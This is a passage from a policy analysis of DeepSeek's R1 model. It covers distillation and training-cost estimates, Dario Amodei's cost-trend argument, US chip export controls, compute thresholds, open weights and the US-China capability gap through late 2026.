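Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, was more critical. He told Science News that RL could work only because V3's base model was already decent at guessing. The magazine added that OpenAI's text in the web data might partly explain why the base model guessed so well. Kambhampati also objected to describing R1-Zero's output as a thought process. Training rewards every token in a correct answer, including dead ends, so he thought it strange to conclude that the model had learned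 anything about the process. DeepSeek responded to the referees' comments by toning down descriptions that made the model sound human.

Kambhampati also warned that a model may have memorised a fixed benchmark. DeepSeek reported that on AIME 2025, which took place after R1's training, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. R1's score was about five points lower than on the 2024 exam, too small a drop for memorisation to explain most of its performance.

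The evidence that DeepSeek copied o1's hidden reasoning is weak, and outsiders have since obtained similar behaviour without using that reasoning. R1 is much more likely to have benefited from text generated by OpenAI's older models in V3's web data. Other developers that trained on web pages from the same period probably had some of this help too.

### Why imitation costs less than discovery

DeepSeek's own experiments show why companies worry about distillation. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B with RL and another to imitate the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1's help.

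| Test | RL on Qwen2.5-32B (%) | Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test and was almost certainly much cheaper to train. The RL run generated over 5 million answers, many of them wrong, while the distilled model was trained on solutions that had already been written. R1's examples averaged 5,355 tokens, so three passes through them come to about 13 billion tokens. Training usually takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 2.5 × 10²¹ operations for this model. An H800 running at a quarter of its peak speed would need about 2,800 hours, costing roughly $5,600 at a rental price of $2 an hour.

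That price excludes the cost of first creating R1. Distillation also has limits, since the student still trailed its teacher by about seven points on AIME. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that further progress may still require stronger base models and more RL.

### What the cost figures cover

DeepSeek first disclosed R1's training cost in the *Nature* paper. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Training R1 took another 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 comes to $294,000.

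This figure excludes V3, though some headlines presented it as the whole cost of R1. DeepSeek put V3's final training run at 2.788 million H800 hours, or $5.58 million at the same hourly price. Together the two cost about $5.9 million, and the reasoning stage accounted for 5% of that. This fits Amodei's guess, made eight months before the disclosure, that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap".

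V3's figure is plausible. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek says it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Finishing in the reported time would require each chip to run at about 22% of its peak 8-bit speed, which is ordinary for a large training run. Outsiders can confirm the model's size from the weights, but not the number of tokens or the hours.

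Both figures cover successful final runs and leave out nearly everything that led to them. Bank of America's analysts called the V3 figure "misleading" because it excluded research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. R1's $294,000 excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, as well as its failed attempts with tree search and step-by-step rewards. Salaries are missing too, and rent at $2 an hour is a poor measure of what it costs to buy and house thousands of chips.

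DeepSeek's low reported costs are compatible with distillation, although FDD argues otherwise. The number of GPU-hours in a training run depends on the model's size and the amount of text, regardless of who wrote it. Copying would mainly have reduced DeepSeek's spending on research and data preparation, which its reported costs never included.

### Amodei's cost trend

Amodei accepted the V3 figure but denied that it was remarkable. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. He also judged that a US company could have matched V3 with about half the computation needed for a leading US model. Together, these estimates mean V3 would be expected to cost about an eighth as much to train as US models developed a year earlier. He concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

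He gave a cost for only one US model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he put at "a few $10M's". Eight times V3's $5.58 million is about $45 million, so V3 cost less than the trend predicted only if Sonnet cost more than that. This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Expected saving | Sonnet cost above which V3 beats the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold fall a year, 12-month gap, V3 two times weaker | 8.0× | $45 million |
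| Same, with a 10-month gap | 6.3× | $35 million |
| Same, with a 7-month gap | 4.5× | $25 million |
| Fourfold fall a year, 12-month gap, equal quality | 4.0× | $22 million |
| 1.68-fold fall a year, 12-month gap, V3 two times weaker | 3.4× | $19 million |

Amodei's dates suggest a gap of less than a year, because elsewhere in the essay he describes V3 as close to US models 7 to 10 months older. Epoch AI later reached a similar estimate, finding that Chinese models had trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The 1.68 figure comes from a paper Amodei's team published in 2020 and counts only gains from better algorithms. It is probably too low for 2024, but it is the only published rate he gives from his own team's work, and he offers the fourfold rate as a guess.

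If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which is a larger drop than the trend predicts over seven months but a smaller one than it predicts over ten. "Roughly on trend" is therefore fair, but "probably not even that" needs more evidence than Amodei gave. Outsiders cannot check Sonnet's exact cost, the internal tests on which he partly based his comparison or, as he acknowledged, V3's token count.

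V3 can fit the trend of falling costs and still be original, because costs fall as engineers find improvements such as MLA. Amodei's calculation is evidence against the idea that DeepSeek had overturned the economics of AI, which had alarmed investors.

### How much followers spend on experiments

A follower should save most on exploration, because it can skip ideas that others have already found not to work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) looked for this saving in company accounts. They reasoned that a company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, so the final training runs of its released models should take a larger share of its research computing budget.

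OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final training runs. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million, as the theory predicts, but only 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, close to OpenAI's share.

Even MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which makes up about 40% of the company's estimated training cost and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though Denain and Wu consider that a lower bound because they could not also remove Hailuo's research costs. They regard the evidence from three companies as inconclusive.

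DeepSeek has not published comparable accounts. If the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 was between 9.6% and 22.6% of the computing cost of developing them, the full cost would be between $26 million and $61 million. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek's share could lie outside that range, but it is a better guide to the cost of developing a model like R1 than $294,000 is.

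## What each reading implied for chip controls, compute rules and the race

R1's low reported cost became a policy issue within days because US policy towards Chinese AI depended on limiting China's access to computing power. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department had restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. If a Chinese company could roughly equal o1 anyway, the restrictions seemed to have failed.

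### Whether efficiency made chip controls futile

The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* made the most direct case against the controls. It argued that better algorithms can overcome scaling laws (the regular improvement in models as developers spend more on training), that the shortage of chips had forced DeepSeek to innovate, and that the controls "no longer have a stranglehold" on AI progress.

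Amodei replied that companies use efficiency gains to train better models. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A discovery that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. It also lets a company with $100 million train a model that would previously have cost $200 million, so whoever has more chips stays ahead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) similarly argues that if both sides benefit equally from a trick, a tenfold gap in computing power remains tenfold.

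The futility argument therefore holds only if US companies could not use DeepSeek's improvements or extra computation had stopped producing better models. Neither was true in January 2025. DeepSeek had published its methods, and OpenAI had already shown that o3 did much better than o1 on ARC Prize's puzzles, and better still with more computation.

The claim that scarcity drove DeepSeek's innovation is partly right. DeepSeek's engineers wrote V3's communication schedule to cope with the slow links of the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules. But MLA and GRPO save memory on any chip, and Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason DeepSeek innovated. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) concluded that DeepSeek had exploited gaps and delays in the controls, and that constraints had encouraged work that richer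 companies neglected. Scarcity may still have held DeepSeek back overall, since nobody knows what the same engineers would have built with more chips.

R1 is less surprising if DeepSeek was a fast follower. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025), Dean Ball, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, accepted that export controls could not have prevented it. He thought the RL method was simple and needed little computation at first. "Discovery can be neither export controlled nor monopolized," he wrote. He still defended the controls because he thought their real use was to limit how widely China could run AI, and he expected the economic and military gains to come from that wide use.

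Yasir Atalan, in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, put more weight on Chinese innovation but still expected a chip shortage to limit Chinese AI services. He wanted narrower controls and better enforcement. He and Ball disagreed less about R1 than about how to design the rules. On either reading of R1, the controls had failed if they were meant to stop China from producing any particular model, but R1 barely tested whether they could limit how much AI China could train and run.

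### The chips DeepSeek had

The scarcity argument also depends on DeepSeek having been short of chips. Amodei cited a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth roughly $1 billion. DeepSeek had not confirmed this. Amodei guessed that major US companies had two to three times as many.

DeepSeek's reported stock consisted of three kinds of chip. Amodei discussed in his essay and in an interview with ChinaTalk how the company might have obtained each.

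| Chip | Legal position in January 2025 | Probable route to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (about 10,000) | Illegal to sell to China since its release | Smuggling, or a shell company in another country |
| H800 | Legal until October 2023 | Purchase before the ban |
| H20 | Still legal | Ordinary purchase |

Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls, which is hard to reconcile with 10,000 H100s in China. The evidence for the H800s is stronger, since DeepSeek reported in its own papers that it trained V3 and R1 on them.

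If the total is about right, DeepSeek had far more computing power than the headlines suggested. A stock of 50,000 similar chips could supply the computing time for V3's final training run in about 56 hours, which would leave the rest of its capacity for experiments, failed runs and serving users. This supports Amodei's view that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than its US rivals.

A Chinese company had apparently acquired $1 billion worth of chips despite the controls, which raises an awkward question for their defenders. Amodei answered that the controls were not designed to stop purchases of a few tens of thousands of chips. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027, and thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but not $10 billion or $100 billion. By his account, the controls would determine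 whether China could compete at that scale, and R1 could not show whether they would succeed.

Other analysts also expected a delay. In *What DeepSeek’s breakthrough says (and doesn’t say) about the ‘AI race’* (2025), Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council compared R1 with the advanced phone chip that Huawei unveiled in 2023, which depended on Dutch machines that Chinese firms had stockpiled before restrictions began. Chinese data centres likewise still ran on tens of thousands of older Nvidia chips. Thibaut expected the controls to matter more once those chips needed replacing, or once US companies had installed Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell.

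R1's training method strengthened one argument for tighter controls. Much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers, which the H20 chip does well, although it is poor at ordinary training. Amodei therefore wanted the US to ban its export to China too.

### Compute thresholds and open weights

Governments had also begun to use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. V3's training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), by the earlier calculation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times V3's total. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about thirty times V3's total. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

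The reasoning stage added little to R1's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and its speculative guess for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. If that guess is right, the EU's compute threshold falls between the two, so it would cover o1 but not R1, a Chinese model of similar ability.

Whether training with less compute defeats compute thresholds depends on who reaches a new ability first. The Diplomat expected DeepSeek's methods to let smaller companies and middle powers compete. If one of them could reach a dangerous ability first with a tenth of the usual compute, a threshold would give regulators no warning. On the follower reading, the first developer still crosses the threshold, and regulators can examine its model before others match it with less compute. R1 fits the follower reading better because it came out four months after o1-preview, but that gap shows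 that the warning may be short.

Compute thresholds have to change over time, but the direction depends on their purpose. Amodei guesses that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fourfold a year, which is probably too fast for compute alone. If compute did fall at that rate, a threshold meant to cover models as capable as o1 would have to drop from 4 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁵ after one year and 2.5 × 10²⁴ after two, and it would cover more and more ordinary developers. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models would have to rise as the largest training runs grew.

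Thresholds based on total training compute also give little weight to RL, which used relatively little compute but mattered most for R1's reasoning. They exclude the compute a model uses while answering.

Open weights make late detection more serious. A regulator can order a company to change or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but DeepSeek cannot recall downloaded copies of R1. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards or distil its abilities into a smaller model. By the earlier estimate, distilling R1 into Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model took about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, a four-thousandth of the EU's threshold, on top of the compute Alibaba had already used.

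Ball acknowledged these risks but judged that neither o1 nor R1 was capable enough for truly dangerous uses, and that the benefits of openness were greater for now. Amodei told ChinaTalk that open weights were mostly "a red herring" because a model's strength mattered far more, though he did not want anyone to release a very powerful model. Epoch AI has since found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026. A regulator who found a dangerous ability in a leading closed model might therefore have only a few months before anyone could download a comparable model.

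### What a US slowdown would do

The race argument depends on what China would do if US companies slowed down. If Chinese companies mainly follow, a US pause would leave them with less to copy, and both countries might slow. But each US release would also help them catch up. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success persuades others to try to repeat it. The follower reading can therefore support either a pause or continuing at full speed while hiding methods and blocking distillation.

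If Chinese companies innovate independently, the US would simply lose its lead by pausing. Amodei told ChinaTalk that people who made this argument against US safety legislation were "absolutely correct". His solution was to widen the lead with export controls and then use part of it for safety, for example six months out of two years. But independent innovation would also make withholding US models and methods less effective, which strengthens the case for negotiating with China. Amodei thought cooperation was worth trying, but doubted that either government would hold back without much stronger evidence of danger.

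How much a US pause would shrink the US lead depends on how much Chinese progress relies on new US work. Suppose the US leads by eight months and pauses for six. If Chinese progress does not rely on new US work at all, the lead shrinks to two months. If half of it does, China advances by three months' worth and the lead shrinks to five months. If all of it does, the lead stays at eight months.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that this hypothetical gap matters more than the present one. They distinguish China's own computing power, talent and data from what it gets from the US, such as smuggled chips and distilled outputs. They pay particular attention to distillation, because it may contribute a lot and US companies can do something about it.

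Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, roughly estimated that the US led China by six to nine months in July 2026 and could have led by a year to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The second figure is hard to check, and Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, was more cautious about distillation. He attributed R1's advance mainly to a change in RL and expected that blocking distillation would slow Chinese companies without stopping them.

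R1 gives mixed evidence on how much Chinese companies depend on US ones. DeepSeek seems to have worked out the details of its method itself, but only after OpenAI had shown that the general approach worked. A US pause before September 2024 might have delayed R1 considerably, but a later one would probably have delayed it much less because OpenAI's demonstration was already public.

People who agreed about R1 still recommended opposite policies. Ball and Thibaut published their articles on the same day, and neither thought the chip controls had failed. Ball warned against a patchwork of state AI laws that might hold back US companies. Thibaut warned that talk of a race gave cover to bad-faith arguments against regulation, and wanted the US to set out what good AI governance would look like.

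### Chip policy from 2025 to 2026

US policy first moved in the direction Amodei wanted, then away from it. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for H20 sales to China, which halted them. It changed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales there. In December Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip.

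Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. In early 2025 Amodei was less worried about this, because a government can cut off rented computing power at once, whereas a company can keep training models on chips it owns. He still thought the US would eventually have to stop the renting, at least on a large scale. By 2026 renting had become important. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3, Moonshot's leading model.

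The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already provide it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-owned users.

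The limit, for one data centre or a linked group, is equivalent to about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. That is generous by the standards of early 2025. R1-Zero's training run would have fitted within it, since DeepSeek used 512 H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. V3's final run would have taken about five months on 750 H800s. A company could still build something like R1 under the new limit, but it would struggle to train the much larger models of late 2026.

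### How far behind Chinese models have been

By the best available measures, the US lead persisted after R1 but did not grow dramatically. Epoch AI puts the average US lead since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated the gap at about eight months when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains how CAISI reached that figure. CAISI fitted a statistical model that jointly estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI system, much as examiners compare students who sat different exams. V4 Pro came out close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had matched models only two months old.

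The gap varied greatly by subject. V4 Pro solved 96% of problems from one university mathematics contest, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it scored 44% on a private test of translating software between programming languages, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. US and British government testers found a similar gap in cybersecurity when they examined Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

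Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, however, concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with the top US model only 2.7% ahead in March (quoted in Business Today, 2026). This need not conflict with CAISI's result, since a few per cent on one scale can represent months of progress. CAISI's result is more informative about difficult work because it covers five subjects and includes tests that developers could not have trained on.

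A fairly steady gap fits poorly with the prediction that efficiency would make chips unimportant, but it does not show that the controls worked. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the steady gap to a difference in total computing power that had not changed much either. Epoch AI and Amodei both expected that difference to grow as US companies built larger data centres. The controls also kept changing, and Chinese companies found ways around them, so the period was not a clean test of strict enforcement.

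### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The first reports of serious delays came in late November 2026. People familiar with the companies told Reuters that the Chinese developer Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One source partly blamed US companies' improved safeguards against distillation, and said the new computing rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

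These accounts are anonymous, and the companies may benefit from blaming US policy for their delays. The new rule took effect in the month Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, so it can explain little of the delay so far. Moonshot's figure is a forecast that assumes a complete loss of access. Z.AI did release GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says matches models three or four times larger. The company is another Chinese developer that turned to efficiency under pressure, but it still wanted to train the bigger model.

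If the reports are accurate, Z.AI depended on distillation in 2026 and Moonshot on rented US chips. The reports say much less about how DeepSeek made R1. DeepSeek used chips it already had, during the short period when, as Amodei had argued, a good reasoning model was cheap to produce. Chinese companies may have become more dependent on US models and chips as spending on RL rose, even if DeepSeek had needed little beyond o1's example.
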